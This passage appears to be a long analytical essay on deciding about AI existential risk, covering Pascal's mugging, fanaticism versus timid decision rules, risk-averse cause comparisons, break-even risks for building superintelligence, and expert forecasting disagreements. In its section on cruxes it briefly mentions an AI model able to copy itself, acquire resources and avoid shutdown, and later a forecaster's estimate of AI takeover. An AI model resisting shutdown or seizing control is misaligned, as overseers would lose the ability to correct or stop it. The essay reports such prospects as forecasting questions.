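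A reader of Lewis's post thought the evidence behind a probability mattered more than its size. Well-understood models can show that a voter has a one-in-50-million chance of deciding an election, and acting on that figure seems sensible, but no such models support estimates of what AI safety work achieves. Another reader described multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 100,000.

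### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) used it as the title of a dialogue about the problem. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to come back the next day with far more money. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

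Pascal's mistake may be to accept the same probability for every promise, however large. He was more careful when the mugger offered money, giving him a one-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. But to refuse 10^100 happy days for this reason, he would have to be sure that the chance of getting them was below one in 10^100, and it is hard to be that sure of anything.

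Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, removes the magic. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The only laboratory that can make a vaccine belongs to a brewery that is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy the stranger a pint. Pascal thinks the chance of the plague is one in a billion and the chance that the pint would then make the difference is one in a million. That gives him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives, or ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99%. The pint is still worth a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (The stranger says 200, but has slipped a decimal place.)

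Balfour's stranger then points out that every action has some tiny effect on the risk of extinction. Driving to one shop instead of another might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the two risks cancel out. The stranger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and with 10 quadrillion lives at stake, even the smallest difference in risk determines which shop Pascal should choose.

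A donor to AI safety has better evidence than Pascal has in either the wager or the mugging. Researchers can test AI systems, publish what they find and see whether companies use it, so the donor doesn't have to rely on the word of the person asking for money. This is a good reason to take the probability more seriously, but it doesn't settle what to do when a probability is well supported and still extremely small.

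### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing such gambles is harder to justify than it looks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and lower the chance of getting them by a thousandth of its value.

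| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond. The first is to adopt a reckless rule, under which it is worth giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently large. The second is to adopt a timid rule, under which one of the trades should be refused however many years the devil offers. The third is to deny transitivity, which requires that whenever one option beats another, it also beats everything that the other one beats. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

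Even a cautious person who follows Buchak's rule, with r(p) = p² and every year counting equally, makes all 50,000 trades, because each one multiplies the risk-weighted value of the ticket by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98. They would stop only if there were an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Jones's utility function has such a limit for income when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, anyone who already consumes about 143 times as much as people do today should refuse an extra 0.1% chance of death, however much income it would bring.

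Diminishing returns seem reasonable for income, but much less so for saving lives, since the billionth person rescued matters as much as the first. A limit on the total value of the world also makes today's decisions depend on distant events. If wonderful civilisations flourished in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be near the limit, and ending poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. The limit doesn't even rule out strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit and nothing anyone does now adds much. So the best policy might be one that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, rather than one that helps everybody if it is false.

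Recklessness has implications that are hard to accept. If any chance of a large enough finite reward, however small, can outweigh any certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must outweigh it too. A reckless person should therefore give up anything finite for any chance of eternal bliss. Another problem arises in a game that offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every prize is finite, so the reckless person must rank the game above all of its possible results and would swap whatever they won for another turn.

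### For and against following the numbers

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless option. In its main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one life with mosquito nets or to research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Such computers might run happy minds forever. The chance that the donation brings this about could be one in 10^100, but success would create infinitely many happy lives. The research therefore has the higher expected value, and still would if the nets saved a billion people.

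Wilkinson defends this conclusion without assuming that expected value is the right rule. Someone who would never give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any larger number might still give up a certainty of saving one life for a large enough number at those odds. If so, multiplying the numbers of lives by 1,000 reverses their choice, although the odds and proportions are the same. If they would refuse to give up even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no number of lives saved at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results less believable than fanaticism.

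The main objection is that letting a billion people die for a one-in-10^100 chance looks insane. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one, and in another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These experiments are good evidence that people wrongly treat 1% as zero, but much weaker evidence that it is a mistake to treat one in 10^100 as zero, since nobody has ever had to make a decision that depended on that difference.

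The opposite view is that people should ignore probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and two philosophers have recently argued for versions of it. Nicholas Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities precisely, so any usable rule has to allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson answers that the threshold set by this margin would need its own margin of error. Someone allowed to ignore chances below one in a million would then be allowed to ignore chances below two in a million, then three, and eventually all chances.

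Bradley Monton argues that following expected value works well only over a long run of decisions, and people live only once, and briefly. Wilkinson replies that this may be right for choices about one's own life, but if the countless people who make moral decisions all follow expected value, their unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed. His reply works best when the gambles are independent. Donors to AI safety are mostly betting on the same event, so a million of them can all fail together. Monton's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for medical research, where thousands of separate projects can fail while one finds a cure.

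A more serious problem for any threshold is that the result depends on how people divide up outcomes and actions. Beckstead and Thomas note that "ten years of happy life" could count as one likely outcome or as billions of slightly different ones, each improbable enough to ignore. Lewis makes the same point about actions. Failing to look before crossing a road once adds perhaps eight in a million to the chance of injury, but a lifetime of not looking is clearly foolish. In AI safety, a threshold of one in a million would allow for the benefit of a $1 billion programme that lowers the risk by one in a thousand, but would treat each of the 10 million $100 donations that could fund it as having no effect.

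Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the threshold by ignoring only the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This solves the first problem, but it makes saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Nobody has a version of the rule with a plausible threshold. For most decisions about AI, this problem matters less than the philosophical debate suggests, because a government or a large foundation can change the risk by far more than one in a million. Small donors can avoid the problem by asking what the whole programme achieves per dollar, unless they care specifically about what their own gift does.

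### Caring about one's own difference

In its series on causes and uncertainty, Rethink Priorities examines this concern and distinguishes three attitudes, each of which a person can have without the others. People who want to avoid the worst outcomes give extra weight to bad states of the world, as Buchak's rule does. People with difference-making risk aversion are reluctant to do things that will probably achieve nothing or may do harm. People with ambiguity aversion are reluctant to rely on probabilities that are themselves very uncertain.

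The first two often conflict. A person who fears the worst outcome will pay for insurance against it, even though the insurance will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. A person who wants to make a difference dislikes the insurance for that reason.

Laura Duffy, who wrote the series' main study of risk in 2023, applied a rule like Buchak's in one of her models to the change a donation makes, instead of to the state of the world. She describes a donor's caution by the chance of saving 1,000 people they would need before giving up the certainty of saving ten. A donor who maximizes expected value needs a 1% chance. One with the risk function p^1.31 needs 3%, which is less cautious than anyone in Pettigrew's examples, where donors with p^1.5 would need nearly 5% and those with p² would need 10%.

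Mild caution of this kind drastically changes the weight given to small chances. Suppose a project has a probability p of preventing a catastrophe and a smaller probability h of causing an equally bad one. The prevention gets a weight of r(p), and the harm gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − h). If p is nine in 10 million and h is one in 10 million, the project has a high expected value. With r(p) = p^1.31, however, the weight of the prevention falls to about one in 90 million and the weight of the harm rises to about one in 8 million, so the donor should do nothing. The table shows how much more likely the project has to be to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one before this donor should support it.

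| Chance that the project prevents a catastrophe | Required ratio of prevention to harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 6 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 24 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | about 100 to 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | about 7,600 to 1 |

The table also suggests the best objection to this attitude. Imagine a large programme with a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of causing one. A single funder with this risk function should pay for it, because its odds of 10 to 1 are better than the 6 to 1 the funder needs. If 10,000 equally cautious donors could each pay for a ten-thousandth of it, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Each would then need odds of 100 to 1, so all of them should refuse, even though the programme and its effects on the world are the same. Difference-making risk aversion is natural, but in a field where thousands of people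 contribute a little each, it can stop them from doing something they would all approve of as a group.

### Duffy's comparison of causes

Duffy compared donations in three areas. For global health, she included the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and campaigns for road safety laws in poorer countries. For animals, she included campaigns to get hens out of cages, machines that stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in the water on shrimp farms. She also modelled two kinds of existential risk project, neither tied to AI. The "risky" kind has a larger expected effect, but it is less likely to have any effect and there is more doubt about whether it would help or harm. The "conservative" kind has a smaller but more dependable effect.

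How much good an existential risk project does depends on how long its effect lasts before something else cancels it. Duffy estimated each project's benefit for two ranges of duration, 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table gives some of her results as powers of ten, so a 3 means $1,000 buys at least 1,000 units of benefit. For expected value, one unit is a year of healthy human life. A negative number means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

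| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Difference-making | Mild ambiguity aversion | Stronger ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long span | 5 | 4 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, long span | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, short span | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, short span | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mosquito nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

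If the effects last for the long span, the existential risk projects have between 5 and 100 times the expected value of the best of the other projects. They keep that advantage when the worst outcomes are given extra weight. With the short span, they do about as well as the cage-free campaigns. Under strict expected-value reasoning, a shorter forecast of how long the effects last can therefore remove most of the case for existential risk work.

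*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review by a supporter of expected value, finds this the most persuasive part of the series. Another study in the series suggests that reductions in existential risk are unlikely to last more than 50 years, in which case even Duffy's short span is too long. The reviewer suggests that AI could be an exception. If the first very powerful system permanently sets the world's course, there may be only one chance to influence that course, and nothing later would cancel the effect.

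Difference-making risk aversion lowers the value of these projects much more. A donor who needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving ten should reject every existential risk project in the study, even with the long span. Duffy also tried a rule that gives extra weight to harms in proportion to their size, and it had much the same effect. The aversion also affects projects in other causes. The road safety campaigns have about the same expected value as the mosquito nets but only a 24% chance of success, and low to moderate levels of the aversion cut their value relative to the nets by at least half.

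Cage-free campaigns remain a good choice under nearly every attitude to risk, because billions of hens are caged, there is good evidence that the campaigns work and, in Duffy's view, there is about a 90% chance that hens have experiences. But their lead over mosquito nets depends on a judgement that a hen's range of welfare is, on average, 29% of a human's. The reviewer objects that the alternatives to expected value also lead to bad decisions, and would weigh rival decision rules by their expected value too. Beckstead and Thomas warn that this prejudges the question, because anyone who does it and gives even a small probability to a reckless rule will end up acting recklessly.

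### Why dependable projects do better

The last two columns of the table apply to a donor who values lower risk for its own sake. This donor isn't bothered that the catastrophe would probably not have happened anyway, but dislikes not knowing how much the project lowers the risk, or whether it raises it. As that dislike grows, the conservative projects keep nearly all their value, while the risky ones become worse than doing nothing.

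For example, estimates of a dependable project's effect might range from 1 to 3 units of risk removed, and estimates of an uncertain project's effect might range from 20 units removed to 10 units added. The midpoints are 2 and 5, so the uncertain project is better on an ordinary average. A donor who gives the pessimistic estimate three-quarters of the weight values the dependable project at 1.5 and the uncertain one at −2.5. Pessimism lowers the dependable project's value only a little, and that value stays positive because even the worst estimate is a reduction in risk.

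Duffy's follow-up for Rethink Priorities makes the same comparison with twelve imaginary projects costing $100 million each. It counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, so its results don't depend on huge numbers of people in the far future. The table shows two pairs of projects with similar expected values. If a project backfires, the harm is usually smaller than the good it would have done if it had succeeded.

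| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Healthy years gained per $1,000 | With slight difference-making risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 188 | still worth funding |
| 90% | 55% | 200 | worse than nothing |
| 90% | 90% | 844 | still worth funding |
| 20% | 55% | 806 | worse than nothing |

If the donor goes by expected value, all four beat mosquito nets, which provide 19 healthy years per $1,000. None beats cage-free campaigns, which provide about 1,100, unless the donor gives hens much less weight than Duffy does. The lower weight reduces the campaigns' figure to 73. To do ten times as much good as the nets, a project has to lower existential risk by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. The dependable projects in the table hold up under small amounts of every kind of caution that Duffy modelled, and sometimes under moderate amounts.

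A donor who is unsure which attitude to take therefore has a reason to prefer projects that are likely to help and unlikely to backfire, even if their expected value is somewhat lower. Such projects are difficult to identify in AI safety. The commenter who raised the danger of causing doom observed that most people in the field think some respected projects are increasing the risk, but disagree about which ones.

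## Whether the disagreement is about facts or values

Two people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence can look for the cause by swapping inputs. One of them first adopts the other's probability of catastrophe and keeps everything else the same. If this changes their verdict, the difference over facts was enough to cause the disagreement. They then return to their own probability and adopt the other's values, which tests in the same way whether the difference over values was enough on its own.

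Whether a disagreement is about facts or values can depend on whose probability or γ is changed. Suppose Anna puts the risk of extinction at 1% and has a γ barely above 1, while Ben puts the risk at 10% and has a γ of 2. Both expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year and leave death rates alone. In Jones's model of a single permanent decision, Anna's break-even risk is 35% and Ben's is 4.9%, so she would build and he wouldn't. Ben would change his mind if he adopted either Anna's probability or her γ, but Anna would change hers only if she adopted both of Ben's. They would therefore agree if the risk were proved to be 1%, but would still disagree if it were proved to be 10%.

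### Building now or never

The table applies the test to the choice between building now and never building, at four probabilities of catastrophe.

| What the chooser assumes | Break-even risk | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people count, and success gives them 1,400 years | 97% | build | build | build | build |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 44% | build | build | build | don't |
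| 10% growth, γ just above 1 | 35% | build | build | build | don't |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | build | build | don't | don't |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | build | build | don't | don't |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% | build | build | build | don't |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 3 | 26.5% | build | build | build | don't |
| Success worth 400, not building 40, catastrophe −4,000 | 8% | build | build | don't | don't |
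| All future lives count, and success brings a vast future | over 99.99% | build | build | build | build |

At 0.1% and 1%, every row favours building, so people who agree on a risk that low can have very different values and still reach the same verdict. (More extreme values can break the agreement. Someone who puts success at only 44 and catastrophe at −4,000 should refuse even a 0.1% risk.)

At a 10% risk, a change in either facts or values can reverse the verdict. Raising γ from just above 1 to 2 changes it from "build" to "don't", but if AI halves the death rate, the verdict is "build" for every γ from 1 to 3. A discovery about medicine could therefore settle an argument between people whose values still differ.

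Halving the death rate is a strong assumption because it doubles life expectancy in Jones's model. A much smaller gain would justify a 10% risk. With 10% growth, life expectancy would have to rise by about 12% if γ is 2 and by about 20% if γ is 3.

A recent forecast is close to those figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports survey results from June and July 2026. The median AI expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 95 if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress therefore adds about 12%, which puts the break-even risk in Jones's model at almost exactly 10% if γ is 2 and growth is 10%. But the same experts expect advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050 under rapid progress. At that growth rate, the break-even risk is about 8% if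 γ is 2 and 6.5% if γ is 3.

On these numbers, people with a γ of 2 or 3 should narrowly refuse a 10% risk of extinction. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats slow AI as the alternative to building and spreads the gain evenly over time. The experts may also agree with Jones about death rates more than the result suggests. An adult's yearly chance of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy. Bostrom's 1,400 years would give a very different answer. The gap between 95 and 1,400 years reflects a disagreement about medicine, which affects the answer as much as any disagreement about the chance of extinction.

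### When to build and what to spend

The choice of launch date depends much more on values. The next table shows the best delay when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People who count every future life and expect a billion good years should wait until another year of research would lower the risk by less than one part in a billion.

| Whose lives count | Start at 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
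|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom's basic model) | now | now | now | 9.4 years |
| Everyone, with a billion years ahead | 110 years | 132 years | 153 years | 169 years |
| Everyone, with a continuing 20% risk of extinction per century | now | now | about 15 years | about 30 years |

Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree by a century and a half about the launch date because only one of them counts future people. Changing the probability hardly narrows the gap, since somebody who considers the next billion years should wait more than a century even if the risk is 0.1%. A more realistic death rate would lengthen the delay in the top row to about five years at a 10% risk, but the gap would still be very wide.

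The bottom row counts the same people as the middle row and differs only in its forecast. It uses Thorstad's case of a species that stays in danger, which reduces the delay at a 10% risk from 153 years to about 15.

Spending decisions also depend on that forecast. A project that removes a fixed fraction of the risk does about 170 times as much good if the risk is 20% as it does if it is 0.12%. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years at today's population, counting future generations multiplies the value of averting extinction by 25 million. If it would last only 500 years, the multiplier is about 12, and the disagreement over probability matters more than whether future generations are counted.

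### Eight weeks of argument

Real people gave the estimates of 20% and 0.12%. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert ended the tournament estimating a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Critics suggested that the two sides had hardly engaged with each other's arguments.

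To test this explanation, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, nine of them superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

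The participants were forecasting human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or an economy of under $1 trillion, for a million years. This definition excludes permanent tyranny over a large population. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 2%, below the concerned group's lowest of 2.4%.

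Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't produce many conversions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

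Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each side could state the other's arguments accurately. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for doom rests on theory. The concerned participants said that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to align a system smarter than people, and that competition makes companies careless. However, three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the other group, and some people on each side felt misunderstood.

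### What explained the gap

The organisers also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Of about 250 suggestions, the question that would bring the two sides closest together was whether an organisation that tests AI models would find one able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

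Most of that narrowing would happen if the answer were no. The concerned participant's estimate would then fall from 22.9% to 19.4%, while the sceptic's would stay at about 0.2%. If the answer were yes, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would barely change, so the gap between them would widen. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a yes, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that answer.

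Some discoveries would matter to only one group. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop from 25% to 2%, and the median among sceptics wouldn't change. Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. Ten of the 22 thought economic growth above 15% in a single year would be a sign of greater danger, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, because people would have to be controlling AI well to profit from it so much.

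The concerned and sceptical groups both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. On a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing, the groups disagreed mainly about timing.

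| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in those thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.) How much the sceptics and the concerned agree depends on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares equally about every generation would see 30% and 40% as nearly the same forecast. But if only people alive now matter, then nothing after about 2130 does, and the two groups remain far apart.

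The organisers concluded that the deepest differences went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate predictions usually fail. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics had more faith in humanity's resilience, and that the two groups disagreed about how well people could coordinate to regulate AI.

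One participant noticed that the two styles of reasoning produce opposite estimates. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. If there are five and each has an even chance, the risk is about 3%. A concerned person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and five even chances then give a risk of about 97%. Neither calculation contains a value judgement, and events in the next few years are unlikely to show which list was the right one to write.

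A theorem by Robert Aumann helps explain why talking didn't settle the matter. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that two rational people with the same starting probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other is rational. The participants knew each other's estimates, but they had started from different assumptions and didn't much trust each other's reasoning, so the theorem didn't apply to them.

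### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. An AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

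This is evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would progress, and some of their scepticism about extinction rested on that view. It is weaker evidence that they misjudged the danger. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Sceptics in the later collaboration already expected powerful AI this century, but they doubted that it would become lethal, and no benchmark measures whether it would.

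Estimates from newer surveys vary widely, partly because the surveys ask different people about different events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the best-known result from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its panel's answers from May and June 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 AI models instead of people.

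| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 (any cause) | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
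| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 10% |

Medians hide most of the disagreement. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, and the safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%. The results also depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a median of about 50% among attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard before anyone had spoken. A critic of the safety leaders' survey complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook and given them memos arguing for it. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

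The language models' estimates varied much less than those of human experts, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is little reason to trust the figure. The 241 models' estimates aren't independent, because the models are trained on much the same text, including a lot of writing about these surveys.

The expert panel gives the most useful comparison, because the same people gave both answers. Their estimate is five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. The 10% can't be applied directly to the table of verdicts, however, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be far less bad than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio holds, a 10% chance of catastrophe means a 2.5% chance of extinction, and someone with a γ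 of 2 should build AI even if it brings only growth.

Experts and superforecasters also now agree about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

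Many critics think these probabilities are too unreliable to use, and some of the best evidence for their view comes from the forecasters themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown any skill at forecasting technology over such long periods, since most research on forecasting covers questions that resolve within two years. Their participants' answers may also be unstable. The concerned group was asked to spend ten minutes on what it would mean if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and treated it as one of the strongest signs of danger. But when the group was asked to spend an hour on the same question, the median member said it would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

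CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability misrepresents what people know. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. The brief calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". It holds that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than randomness. CSET therefore wants policymakers to assess the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur separately from the strength of the evidence that it won't.

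Giving a range for the risk is more honest than giving a single number, but people still have to decide. A government that allows superintelligence is acting as if the risk were below its break-even level, and one that bans it is acting as if the risk were above. Both rely on a number, even if they never state it. So do people who would rather not discuss the matter. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Giving present harms all the attention makes sense only if the chance of doomsday is very low or nobody can do anything about it, and both of those are factual claims.

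A decision depends only on whether the risk is above or below a threshold, so a vague estimate is often good enough. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of at least 10% and can't rule out 40%. Someone with a break-even risk of 97% should build wherever the true risk lies in that range, and someone with a break-even risk of 4.9% should refuse. The uncertainty matters to someone with a break-even risk of 29%, which falls inside the range. If they give the two ends equal weight, they will act on a risk of 25% and build. If ambiguity aversion leads them to give the higher end three-quarters of the weight, they will act on 32.5% and refuse. Two people with the same evidence and the same break-even risk can therefore choose differently because they have different attitudes to uncertainty.

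The objection is therefore strongest against precise spending targets, which change whenever the probability is adjusted. It is much weaker against a decision whose break-even risk is far outside the plausible range.

### Inputs that mix facts and values

The test assumes that each input is either a fact or a value, but several are partly both, including the curvature of utility, γ. Economists estimate γ from behaviour, such as how much people will pay for insurance, and whether people behave as if their γ were 1.5 or 2 is a matter of fact. This matters because, if AI brings only growth, the break-even risk is at least twice as high at 1.5 as at 2. But people's behaviour doesn't establish which γ a government should use. People may choose badly, and a preference about next year's salary may be a poor guide to a gamble with everybody's life. Nobody has ever chosen between ordinary wealth and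 a thousand times as much, so the upper part of the curve is an extrapolation.

Happiness raises a similar problem. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and that average has hardly changed in a decade. Most groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect it to be about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advances, and no group's median forecast is above 6.1. If these scores measured how good a year of life is, with zero no better than being dead, a rise to 5.6 would justify a risk of only 3% and a rise to 6.1 a risk of 11%, leaving aside any gain in lifespan. The forecast could be right and the conclusion still wrong, because people who grow richer and healthier may raise their standards, and we couldn't then tell from a survey alone whether their lives had improved.

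Moral status is harder still, because whether a machine has experiences may be a fact, but there is no agreed way to check, and how much its preferences would matter without experiences is a question of value. The answer affects the probability of catastrophe as well as its value, because it helps determine what counts as a catastrophe. Several respondents in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* explained what they took "disempowerment" to mean. One didn't count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

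Under the same survey, a commenter gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He broadly accepted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. His probability of doom is then 35% if doom means losing control, about 17% if he counts expected deaths, and about 9% if only extinction qualifies. If the break-even risk is 29% and he values the event in question at zero, he should refuse to build under the first definition and agree to build under the other two, even though his forecast is the same in all three cases. Some of the spread in survey answers may likewise come from different values rather than different forecasts.

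### Whether people believe what suits their values

Values could also influence the forecasts themselves. People have a motive to think AI is safe if they long for a cure for ageing, or dangerous if they have built careers on preventing disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility of motivated reasoning but did not test for it, and they list the influence of personality and social ties as a subject for future research.

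Some of their results are at least consistent with it. For the sceptics, the most informative 2030 question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned participants, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. That change would make no difference to the median sceptic. People may be following their friends, or they may reasonably expect that whatever convinces people they trust would convince them too. The organisers think the second explanation is more likely.

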